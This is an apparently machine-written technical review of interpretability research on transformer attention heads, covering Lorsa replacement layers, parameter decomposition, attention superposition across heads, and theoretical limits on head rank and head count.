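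Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link the problem to the narrow range of directions in which attention layers write. They measure this range with the effective rank. If $p_k$ is each singular value's share of the total, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If their shares are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank falls to 2.56, or 64% of the maximum, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

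Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The difference appeared in several model families and on several datasets. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of its benefit to the model's predictions, while the same recovery for MLP outputs took 95% of the dimensions.

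A dictionary normally starts with features pointing in random directions. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of these directions fit the real outputs badly, so the features never become active enough to be useful. They instead started the features inside the subspace where the outputs vary most. In an SAE with a million features, this change and an optimiser designed for sparse activity reduced the share of inactive features from 87% to below 1%. Without that optimiser, many features remained inactive at that size.

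The same approach greatly reduced the number of inactive heads in a Lorsa layer with 32,768 heads and made the layer more accurate. But Wang and colleagues also initialized each group's QK circuit by copying an original head's, so the choice of subspace may not explain all of the improvement. Narrow outputs and inactive features are strongly correlated, but they acknowledge that the causal link between the two is unresolved.

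They also suggest that superposition between heads partly explains the narrow outputs, because heads in superposition write to overlapping subspaces. Redundant heads would overlap too, so the narrow outputs are weak evidence of superposition. Much of the narrowing comes from the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions of the heads' joined output far more than others.

### Using Lorsa to trace circuits

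Replacing attention layers could help attribution graphs show why information moves from one position to another. Graphs built from MLP transcoders usually hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they leave this out, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

He and colleagues made an early attempt to fill this gap in a two-layer transformer, using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs. They obtained a clear graph of induction but found nothing more interesting, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. In early attempts on larger models, they had not found Lorsa heads that contribute to the queries or keys of other Lorsa heads, as a previous-token head does for an induction head.

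By April 2026, their team, OpenMOSS, had extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that draws these graphs, with Lorsa heads and transcoder features as separate kinds of node. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the query features, key features and pairs of features that contribute most to the head's attention. Each released layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, of which 64 are active at a time, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

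These lists address a question that earlier graphs left open, but they explain the QK circuit shared by a group of Lorsa heads rather than an individual head. Two heads in the same group have identical attention scores, even if one moves names and the other moves dates.

Far more heads can share a QK circuit than in the original experiments. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation for the method, includes example settings for Qwen3-1.7B with 65,536 Lorsa heads and 16 QK circuits, so 4,096 heads share each circuit. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads per layer, so a replacement with these settings divides what the heads move into thousands of pieces but has no more attention patterns than the original layer.

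OpenMOSS also strongly recommends starting a Lorsa layer from the original model's attention weights. This helps training, but each group then begins as a copy of one original head. If researchers repeated the count of original heads per unit on such a layer and found a higher share of single-head units, the increase could be partly due to this starting point.

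## Can one computation be traced through the weights of several heads?

In one small language model, a single rule for attending to recent tokens is spread across the weights of most heads in a layer. Bushnaq, Braun and their colleagues at Goodfire found it with parameter decomposition, which splits a model's own weights into simple parts. With multitoken transcoders and Lorsa, researchers instead train new components to imitate an attention layer, and these may compute the right output differently from the original layer.

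The result is good evidence that several heads can carry out one behaviour together. But researchers can also see the behaviour in one head on its own, so the result is not the confirmed example of attention superposition that Luger and colleagues are looking for.

### Splitting the weights

A model usually stores the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one tall matrix. In the Goodfire model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each layer has six heads of 128, so the first 128 rows belong to the first head, the next 128 to the second, and so on. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a small remainder:

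$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Each part reads the stream along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. In the query matrix, $u_c$ contains 128 numbers for each head, so one part can change the queries of all six heads. The part belongs to a single head only if the numbers for the other five are zero.

Many different sums would reproduce the same matrix. Training looks for one in which the model needs as few parts as possible on any input. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part at each token, from 0 to 1, and the method then weakens the less important parts:

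$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed, and the model's predictions should remain the same in every case. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training tries some at random and searches for others that change the predictions as much as possible.

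Requiring this for every combination rules out parts that merely cancel each other. Suppose a decomposition splits a weight of 5 into 5, 3 and −3. Removing the last two together changes nothing, but removing only one leaves 8 or 2. The requirement also makes training less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow parts, since the parts that should be inactive on a given text would add their output whenever they were switched back on. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many parts available, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra features.

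A few parts of a model can predict a word well on their own and still fail the worst-case test. Given the prompt "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Removing all but six of the model's parts raises this to 0.895, but restoring a damaging selection of the other parts lowers it to below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts still gives 0.443 under the same kind of test.

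The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on ordinary text and code. Its decomposition uses about 10,000 parts in all, and about 205 at any one token. Randomly weakening the unimportant parts raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, the loss it had about 27% of the way through training.

The decomposition is less reliable under adversarial search. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83, but after 160 steps it is 25, so the predictions are completely different. Some of the parts labelled unimportant can therefore have a large effect in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust than this, but not necessarily completely robust, because a search can also exploit random interference from parts the model barely uses.

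### From parts to attention scores

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits every attention score. If the query parts are $u_c v_c^T$ and the key parts are $\tilde u_k \tilde v_k^T$, the score in head $h$ before scaling is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,k} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\bigl(u_c^h \cdot R_{i-j}\,\tilde u_k^h\bigr)\,(\tilde v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Here $u_c^h$ and $\tilde u_k^h$ are the 128 numbers that belong to head $h$. The first factor measures how active the query part is at the current token, and the last measures how active the key part is at the earlier token. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens. In layer 1, the second of the four layers, the model uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, so each score is a sum over 720 pairs.

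Distance matters because this model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys, represented by $R_{i-j}$. Suppose a query and a key point the same way when the tokens are adjacent, and move apart by 30 degrees for each additional token between them. Their dot product is then 1 at a distance of one token, 0.87 at two, 0.5 at three and 0 at four. A pair of parts that responds to every token can therefore still favour recent ones. (Real heads combine many rotation speeds.)

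### One rule in most of a layer

The largest query part and the largest key part in layer 1 form such a pair. The query part is important at 96.7% of tokens and the key part at 99.8%. Together they raise attention scores at short distances and have a weak or negative effect at longer ones.

Both parts have their largest weights in head 1.1, which looks like an ordinary previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. They have substantial weights in other heads, where they also favour recent tokens. Only head 1.4 seems to have no role in this behaviour.

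To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query parts one at a time and measured average attention over many prompts. Removing the largest part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other part made no visible difference.

That ablation removes more than one behaviour, because the same query part also works with other key parts. The researchers therefore examined individual prompts and subtracted only what this pair of query and key parts adds to the scores. Attention to recent tokens again disappeared in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

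The same pair can have different effects in different heads. Suppose there are ten tokens, all with a score of 0 before the pair contributes, and the pair adds 4 to the preceding token's score in one head and 2 in another. The preceding token then gets 86% of the attention in the first head and 45% in the second. Without the pair, it gets 10% in both.

However, the method favours parts that span heads. Suppose six heads had each learned separately to attend to recent tokens, but all read the same nearly constant signal from the stream. The training penalty counts parts, so it would be lower for one part covering all six heads than for six separate parts. That one part would still have rank one because the heads share a reading direction. The finding that no query or key part in layer 1 sits in a single head is therefore partly a result of how the method counts parts. Bushnaq and colleagues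 call weights in several heads only weak evidence of a shared computation.

In the comments on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the post that announced the work, a reader thought the method relied on each part being important at only a small share of tokens. Another commenter gave the recent-token pair as a counterexample, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that were all in use at every token. The recent-token pair is in use at almost every token, so it could be one rule in five heads or several similar rules that the method has merged. The ablations show that the heads depend on the same signals, but that would be true in either case.

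### Different information from the same tokens

If the heads all moved the same information, they would be backup copies of one previous-token head. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions of the residual stream that each head reads from and writes to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more.

The heads' reading directions were about as similar to each other as those of random matrices, or slightly less similar, while their writing directions were about as similar as random ones or slightly more. The researchers tentatively conclude that the heads read mostly different information from the same recent tokens. One head can read at most 128 dimensions of the stream, while five can read up to 640. Elhage and colleagues had earlier reported pairs of heads that share an attention pattern for this reason.

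Different subspaces can still overlap somewhat. In a 768-dimensional space, a typical vector in one random 128-dimensional subspace has a sixth of its squared length in another. But the heads clearly aren't near-copies, which makes this case stronger than the usual examples of several induction heads with the same job, where redundancy is a simpler explanation.

For example, in the "princess" prompt, a value part in layer 3 moves the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", where the model predicts "her". The query and key parts involved are active almost everywhere and don't seem specific to princesses or gender, so Bushnaq and colleagues believe the information travels by general attention to the previous token.

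### Punctuation and "there is"

The query part in the recent-token rule also works with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". This key part is important at 16% of tokens. The pair affects nearly every head in the layer, but at different distances. Head 1.4 attends to punctuation many tokens back, heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend only a few tokens back, and the pair mainly makes head 1.1 attend more to the current token when that token is a boundary.

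More than a dozen value parts are often important at the same tokens as the punctuation key part, so the heads probably move several kinds of information about the boundary. That information could help the model close brackets or continue a bulleted list, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use it or report an ablation like the one for recent tokens. Their evidence comes from the weights and from what the pair adds to the attention scores on particular prompts.

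Head 1.1 contributes both to attending to recent tokens and to attending to punctuation, and other heads also contribute to each behaviour. If the two behaviours count as unrelated, the head is polysemantic and the behaviours it contributes to are also distributed across heads.

A third behaviour links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there". Its query part responds to most such verbs. One key part detects "it", and another responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The query part usually becomes important only after one of these three words. In "she is", it responds to "is" but normally has no effect, because no key part matches it. The behaviour often makes mistakes, and can attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

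This behaviour is much less distributed than the other two. The query part has its largest weights in head 1.3, smaller ones in head 1.5 and negligible ones elsewhere. No part of the computation is confined to a single head, but one head performs most of it.

### Heads that count characters together

The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 break lines depend on one another more strongly than any of these. In text with a fixed line width, the model needs a count of the characters in the current line, but tokens don't include character counts. Researchers found that five heads in layer 0 together predict this count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and that 11 heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

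Each counting head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Suppose one head attends to the newline for 5 tokens and then spreads its attention over a range of 10 tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the head writes an estimate of 20 characters while it attends to the newline. Once the newline gets no attention, the line must be at least 15 tokens long, and the estimate becomes 60. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points, and the sum of all the heads' outputs follows the character count much more closely than any single head's output does.

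A later group of heads compares the count with the line width to compute how many characters are left. One of these heads has nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters, and a third's between 5 and 15, so the three together can distinguish the two cases. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions. Removing those two dimensions makes predictions substantially worse only where the next token is a newline.

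The researchers could still describe each head separately, and each head's quirks helped them predict the model's mistakes. Some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

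It is uncertain how far this method of comparing quantities extends to other models. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested three open models on bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They looked for the step in which a head's query and key weights rotate one quantity relative to another so the two can be compared. The effect depended on the model's architecture and was strongest in Qwen3-4B.

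### Does any of these cases qualify as superposition?

By the test that Luger and colleagues set in May 2026, a behaviour must be hard to read in any one head but clear in several together. They had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The known cases compare as follows:

| Behaviour | Heads involved | Can researchers read it in one head? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens | Five of the six in layer 1 | Yes, clearly in head 1.1 |
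| Punctuation | Nearly all six in layer 1 | Partly, in head 1.4 |
| "It is" and "there is" | Mainly head 1.3, also 1.5 | Probably, in head 1.3 |
| Line breaking in Haiku 3.5 | Several at each step | Yes, each head has a clear role |

Recent-token attention fails the test because head 1.1 is a typical previous-token head. A researcher who averaged attention by distance would notice the behaviour in that head and several others without decomposing any weights. The decomposition also shows that the heads share query and key parts.

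The line-breaking heads also fail the test, even though only the sum of their outputs represents the number of remaining characters across the full range. A behaviour can therefore depend essentially on several heads and still fail, because the test concerns what researchers can understand as well as how the model computes.

The punctuation behaviour comes closest to a single computation that can be traced through several heads. In most heads it competes with stronger attention to other tokens, and in head 1.3 even its general pattern is unclear. A useful experiment would be to remove the pair's contribution from one head at a time, then from all of them together, and measure the effect on predictions that need the last boundary, such as closing brackets. If researchers could not recognise the behaviour in any head's ordinary attention pattern, but removing the pair from all the heads caused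 a specific error, the case for superposition would be much stronger.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have found superposition either, and they describe only three behaviours for the six heads in layer 1. The layer may have many more, since it uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts. But nobody has yet counted the behaviours, and the number of parts doesn't determine how many there are, because behaviours can share a part. The recent-token and punctuation rules, for example, share a query part.

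The two papers therefore agree on the facts. One reports computations that span heads, and the other sets a narrower test that no case in either paper meets. Luger and colleagues published on 4 May, a day before Goodfire announced its results, so their statement was probably not a judgement on those results. The indirect evidence from Jermyn and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't identify a behaviour that meets the test.

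The Goodfire model may also be too small to count as a "real LLM", a term Luger and colleagues don't define. It learned from natural text, so it is more realistic than a toy model trained on an artificial task, but it is much smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5. Luger and colleagues might want any example confirmed in a larger model. The Goodfire cases would be excluded whatever the model's size, because none of them clearly meets the rest of the criterion.

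The papers may differ more over what a good unit would look like. Luger and colleagues doubt that rank-one heads can approximate every real head well, and expect some attentional features to need several dimensions. VPD reproduces the original weights almost exactly, so approximation is less of a problem, but a complex behaviour can be split across many rank-one parts. Bushnaq and colleagues' method for grouping parts only groups those that are important at the same token, so it can miss an induction rule, whose query and key parts normally act at different positions.

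### Attempts on larger models

Researchers have so far learned little about distributed attention by applying parameter decomposition to larger models. The VPD announcement called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says, more cautiously, that the technique will probably need further changes before it works at larger scale.

An earlier attempt, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), decomposed an induction circuit in a toy transformer. The toy model had one head per layer, so it could not have shown a behaviour spread across heads within a layer. The paper also decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences about athletes and their sports. With so little data, most of the model goes unused, and training can add new computation to the unused parts instead of finding the computation already there.

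Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran the main test on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They retrained VPD on one matrix from each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. To measure how coherent the parts were, they gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

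| Model and matrix | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, first MLP matrix, layer 0 | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, second MLP matrix, layer 13 | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output matrix, layer 17 | 22% | 57% |

VPD was therefore near chance on both larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored parts with low importance. They suspect that VPD does poorly because much of its training signal must pass back from the final prediction through every later layer. But training VPD to reproduce the matrix's own output as well improved it by only two to six percentage points, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also tested single matrices with an average of 32 active parts, whereas Goodfire decomposed a whole model together. The results give serious reason to doubt that VPD scales, but they don't show how well a carefully tuned decomposition of an entire large model would work.

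ASPD ties each part to a feature learned from the residual stream and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output directly. It drops the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because the training losses used to enforce it had mixed or harmful effects. ASPD's parts are easier to interpret, but without that requirement it loses VPD's main protection against parts that look meaningful but don't match the model's real mechanism.

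Cao and colleagues then applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and looked for the known circuit that outputs "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. In head 5.5, an induction head, they found one query part that responds to names and one key part that responds to tokens after names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. Parts of this head and of head 3.0, which detects repeated names, also feed into head 8.6, which helps later heads avoid the repeated name.

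These connections show how heads in different layers pass information to one another. They don't show whether several heads in the same layer share one computation, because Cao and colleagues looked for parts in heads whose roles earlier researchers had already described. The decomposition was also too coarse in places. For example, the induction head needs a signal for "the token after John", but the part they found responds to a token after any name.

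*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned Goodfire's small 67M model by changing selected parts. Training only the one part whose description was exclusively about German improved results immediately. This is modest evidence that such descriptions identify parts with predictable effects, but it doesn't test whether attention parts that span several heads also exist in larger models.

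## Is the head a privileged unit of computation?

Researchers who call heads "privileged" may mean that the architecture fixes how a layer divides into heads, so that no other division would compute the same function. They may also mean that training tends to give each head its own job, or only that heads are convenient to remove and replace. Mathematical results largely support the claim about architecture, at least for where a layer attends. But this doesn't imply that training tends to give each head its own job. The architecture also fixes how an MLP divides into neurons, because each neuron has its own ReLU, yet many neurons are polysemantic.

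### The softmax keeps heads apart

Suppose a layer with two heads had no softmax and used the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ directly as attention weights. If the heads' OV matrices are $W_1$ and $W_2$, each attended token $x$ contributes $(s_1W_1 + s_2W_2)\,x$ to the output. Two different heads would contribute exactly the same:

$$s_1W_1+s_2W_2=(s_1+s_2)\,\frac{W_1+W_2}{2}+(s_1-s_2)\,\frac{W_1-W_2}{2}$$

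The new heads might need twice as many dimensions, but the layer's output would give no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

Because softmax isn't linear, one head that applies two rules behaves differently from two heads that apply one each. Since $e^{s_1+s_2}=e^{s_1}e^{s_2}$, adding two scores inside one head multiplies their effects, whereas separate heads add their outputs. Suppose one rule adds 3 to the score of every name and another adds 3 to the score of every recent token. The context has ten tokens: a recent name, an old name, another recent token, and seven that match neither rule. A single head that applies both rules gives the recent name 90% of its attention. If two heads apply one rule each, both give the recent name 42%, but the first gives the old name just as much, and the second gives the other recent token just as much. The division into heads therefore affects whether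 the layer picks out tokens that satisfy both rules or tokens that satisfy either.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the division of an attention layer into heads is almost always unique. If the heads all have different QK circuits, their outputs can cancel on every input only if every OV circuit is zero. Two layers that compute the same function must therefore have heads with the same QK and OV circuits, though perhaps in a different order. The proof requires full-rank weight matrices, a condition that fails only for exceptional weights. It also covers rotary position encoding, the rotation of queries and keys that the Goodfire model uses.

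This result limits the test of polysemanticity that Luger and colleagues proposed, which would split the line-width head into three heads. If each new head has its own rule for where to attend, the three can't match the original on every possible input. They could still match it approximately, or on the inputs the model receives in practice. The theorem allows any vectors as input, while a real layer receives a much narrower range, so two different divisions into heads might be impossible to tell apart in practice.

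The number of separate softmaxes also limits what a layer can compute, however wide its heads are. Hsu and Xu's bound for detecting an odd number of 1s, a task known as parity, is one example. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, give a short proof that shows where the limit comes from. Take one head and two bits. The head divides a weighted sum by a positive total, so its decision depends only on the sign of the sum, $N(x_1,x_2)$. Each token adds its own term to this sum, which means that

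$$N(0,0)-N(0,1)-N(1,0)+N(1,1)=0$$

For the answer to be correct, $N$ must be negative for 01 and 10 but not for 00 and 11. The left side would then be positive, which is a contradiction. A second head avoids this because putting the two heads' fractions over a common denominator multiplies terms from one head by terms from the other, and these products can depend on both bits.

Attention layers with $k$ heads produce terms that depend on at most $k$ bits, so they cannot compute the parity of $k+1$ bits, even with unlimited numerical precision. This proof covers only a single layer without an MLP. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) finds a similar bottleneck when a model has fewer heads than things it must retrieve at once.

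### What the weights leave open

The OV side is looser. If two heads have the same attention pattern $A$, their outputs combine into that of one head:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}W_1x_j+\sum_j A_{ij}W_2x_j=\sum_j A_{ij}(W_1+W_2)\,x_j$$

Two heads with the same attention pattern can be combined into one, though the combined head may need up to twice as many dimensions. One head's OV matrix can also be split into any number of pieces, as long as they all keep the same pattern. If a model uses two heads with one pattern to carry more information, whether they count as one unit or two is a matter of convention. Trained heads rarely have exactly the same pattern, so treating two of them as one is usually only an approximation.

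Directions inside a head are also partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$ leaves their product unchanged. For example, $M$ can rotate a value of (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), and the output matrix can undo the rotation. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of a value vector represents. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate values into a form that is easier to store at low precision.

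Queries and keys have the same freedom in the original transformer, but the rotation can't mix different heads. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that this freedom makes half of the query and key weights redundant in a single full-width head, but only $1/(2H)$ of them with $H$ heads, or one-sixteenth for the eight heads of the 2017 model. Because only the product of the query and key matrices matters, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) describes heads by $W_{QK}$ instead of $W_Q$ or $W_K$.

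Rotary position encoding removes most of the remaining freedom in choosing $M$. It rotates the coordinates of queries and keys in pairs, each pair at its own speed, so $M$ may only rotate and rescale within each pair. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. Each pair's contribution to the score is then well defined at every distance, so the architecture defines parts smaller than the head. However, the softmax receives only the sum of these contributions, so the pairs don't have separate attention patterns.

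### Heads that share or mix their parts

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing keys and values among several heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each group has four heads. If head $h$ belongs to group $g$, its circuits are

$$W_{QK}^h=(W_Q^h)^TW_K^g,\qquad W_{OV}^h=W_O^hW_V^g$$

Each head still has its own softmax, so the argument about where heads attend still holds. But the heads in a group share a key matrix, so what they read is no longer independent. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that rescaling a group's key matrix requires the inverse rescaling of the queries of every head in the group. If all four heads in a group respond to the same key feature, the shared matrix may fully explain this, so it isn't good evidence that the heads cooperate.

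Sharing also limits what two heads with the same pattern can do. If they are in the same group, their combined OV matrix is $(W_O^1+W_O^2)W_V^g$, which still reads only $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, so one ordinary head could replace both. The second head therefore can't be carrying information the first has no room for, which is the usual explanation for such pairs.

*Interleaved Head Attention* (2026) mixes heads more thoroughly by letting each attention pattern draw on the keys of all the heads. For one task that takes $k$ ordinary heads, it needs only about $\sqrt{k}$. Four heads could then replace 16 on that task, probably because four sets of queries and four sets of keys make 16 pairs. Here "head" could mean one of the four stored sets of weights or one of the 16 attention patterns. It is the patterns that the architecture keeps separate, because the softmax acts on them.

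### Evidence from engineering for whole heads

Heads are easy to ablate, and choosing among them has proved useful in engineering. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) modified Qwen3-1.7B so that three-quarters of its heads used linear attention, aiming to keep ordinary attention in the heads that needed it most. Linear attention takes less computation, but it compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, so it is worse at recalling exact details.

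To find the heads that matter for retrieval, researchers hid items such as numbers in long texts and asked the model to retrieve them. They then replaced each head's output with its output on a copy of the text that contained a different answer. Only 29 of the 448 heads passed their threshold for importance, while 407 had almost no effect. The important heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both important heads and heads with almost no effect. Removing only the top few made retrieval collapse, but removing the same number at random did far less damage.

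The table gives retrieval accuracy for a single hidden item after retraining. The model's original context limit was 32,000 tokens.

| How the researchers chose the quarter of heads to keep | 16,000 and 32,000 tokens | 64,000 to 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The same heads in every layer | 86% | 63% |
| At random across the model | 59% | 33% |
| The most important in each layer | 91% | 65% |
| The most important in the whole model | 99% | 82% |

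This is strong evidence that heads are a better unit than layers for this purpose. It doesn't cover comparisons with smaller units or combinations of heads, and a head that is essential for retrieval may have other jobs too. Grouped-query attention also makes the result slightly less clear. The final model kept ordinary attention in 25% of its heads but needed 35% of the original memory for keys and values, probably because each of those heads needs the keys and values of its whole group.

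### Subspaces inside a head

A head that performs several functions might still consist of simple parts, such as the pairs of query and key directions that singular value decomposition finds. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella ask when these directions correspond to real features.

A toy model with one attention head stored 20 features in ten dimensions. The head had to attend when the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the decomposition had a single large term, whose two directions matched the two features. In a larger model with 20 such pairs, all 40 features lined up with singular directions. During training, the features that the head used also became perpendicular to the rest, which reduced interference.

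For a head that uses one pair of features, alignment is provably exact if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little. Real features are harder to arrange this way, because many heads read the same residual stream and each would benefit from a different arrangement.

There is a further difficulty if two matches are equally strong. Writing them as $u_1v_1^T$ and $u_2v_2^T$,

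$$u_1v_1^T+u_2v_2^T=\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^T+\tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^T$$

If the original directions are perpendicular, the new ones are too once rescaled, and nothing in the decomposition favors either set. Heads without a softmax would be interchangeable for the same reason. This problem did not arise in the toy model with 20 pairs because every pair had a different target strength.

In real models the true features are unknown, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular terms should account for most of the token's advantage in score over the others. They examined heads in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 that help choose the right name in sentences about two people. In Pythia, one to four of the 64 terms were typically enough. Randomly rotating the singular directions removed this sparsity, so the matrix's low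 rank alone does not explain it.

The count somewhat understates how many terms matter, because it stops as soon as the chosen terms add up to at least the full advantage. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −3, the total is 3, so the first term alone counts as enough even though the other three also matter. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. Cho and colleagues labelled only the three strongest directions in each part of a head, so they may have missed directions that matter a great deal on particular text.

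### Units that cross heads

The best argument for units that cross heads is that training rewards the right sum of outputs, whichever heads supply it. The uniqueness theorem is compatible with this argument, because it identifies what each head computes without showing that each head has a separate purpose. Two heads can have completely determined weights and still make sense only together, as in the toy models where one head cancels the other's prediction. The best example in a real model is the rule for attending to recent tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues traced through five heads. Franco and colleagues also cite evidence that some singular directions are nearly identical in several heads.

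A behaviour could therefore use one small subspace in each of several heads, as the rule for recent tokens does. Each head would still matter, because the rule competes with others for attention within it. On present evidence, the head is a natural unit for computing attention patterns, but there is little reason to expect behaviours to line up with individual heads.

### Can the units be simple?

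Even the right units might be hard to understand. Jermyn and colleagues looked for simple ones with a method they call QK diagonalization, which learns matched pairs of query and key features. If $f_i$ is the strength of a feature in the query at position $t$ and $g_i$ is that of its partner in the key at position $s$, the attention score is

$$S_{ts}=\sum_i f_i(q_t)\,g_i(k_s)$$

Training makes the resulting attention pattern match the original head's. Singular value decomposition already expresses the exact score of a 64-dimensional head as a sum of 64 products of this kind, so the new features are useful only if far fewer than 64 are active at once.

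Jermyn and colleagues could not reduce the error to about a quarter of its natural scale with so few features. In almost every version they tried, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many others were available. When they trained on one head, the others were almost never active. When they trained on a whole layer, the others tended to cancel out, with half raising scores and half lowering them.

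The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and many went beyond matching identical tokens. Some performed induction on surnames, others on words for directions or on syllables beginning with C or K.

Jermyn and colleagues suspected that features made from a single pair of directions can't describe attention patterns efficiently, though poor training could also have explained their results. They turned to features that compare several dimensions at once. Franco and colleagues' results seem more encouraging, but their test was easier because they explained the score of one token at a time, in heads already known to matter for the task, while Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce whole attention patterns.

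A head often needs more than one dimension to pick out a particular token. A rank-one head scores a token by multiplying one number from the query by one number from the key. If three tokens have keys of 1, 2 and 3, a positive query gives the highest score to the 3 and a negative query gives it to the 1, so no query can favour the 2. With two dimensions, the keys can lie on a circle, and a query that points towards any one of them gives it the highest score.

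Luger et al. hope that most attentional features will need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have already interpreted other kinds of feature. But they think some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Their candidate is the answer-selection head, which matches many kinds of relevant content but always copies. The narrow heads in He et al. also suggest that some units are larger, because they worked well only with full-size QK circuits. Even if researchers split up polysemantic heads, each resulting unit could therefore still be hard to describe.

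Theoretical results confirm that many small heads can't always replace a large one. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies a layer that must output whichever of several vectors is closest to the query. All the vectors have length 1 and random directions. One head with as many dimensions as the vectors can do this for any number of them if $W_{QK}$ is a large multiple of the identity matrix, so that the attention score measures similarity.

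If the vectors have $d$ dimensions and each head has rank $r$, keeping the squared error below $\epsilon$ takes at least roughly $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ heads. For very high accuracy, the required number grows exponentially with $d-r$. These bounds hold even with only two vectors to choose from. They also hold if every head has a full-rank OV matrix and can replace the softmax with any other function of the query and the $r$ dimensions it reads from each key. The limitation therefore comes from each head reading the vectors along only a few directions, while similarity depends equally on all of them, rather than from the output width or the softmax.

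Adding a second layer reduces the number of heads needed. With two vectors, a random head of rank one chooses the right vector slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote among many such heads will usually be right. The first layer can't take this vote because it only adds the chosen vectors together. Amsel and colleagues construct a second layer that counts the votes using labels attached to the vectors, so the number of heads grows only as $d^3$. They conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size can do the task for every number of vectors.

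In experiments from their paper, later retitled *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, models had to find the farthest of 16 vectors in 64 dimensions. With one layer, a single head of rank 64 succeeded, but even 128 heads of rank 32 failed. Adding layers narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Together with the parity result, this means that the number of heads and their width can't fully substitute for each other.

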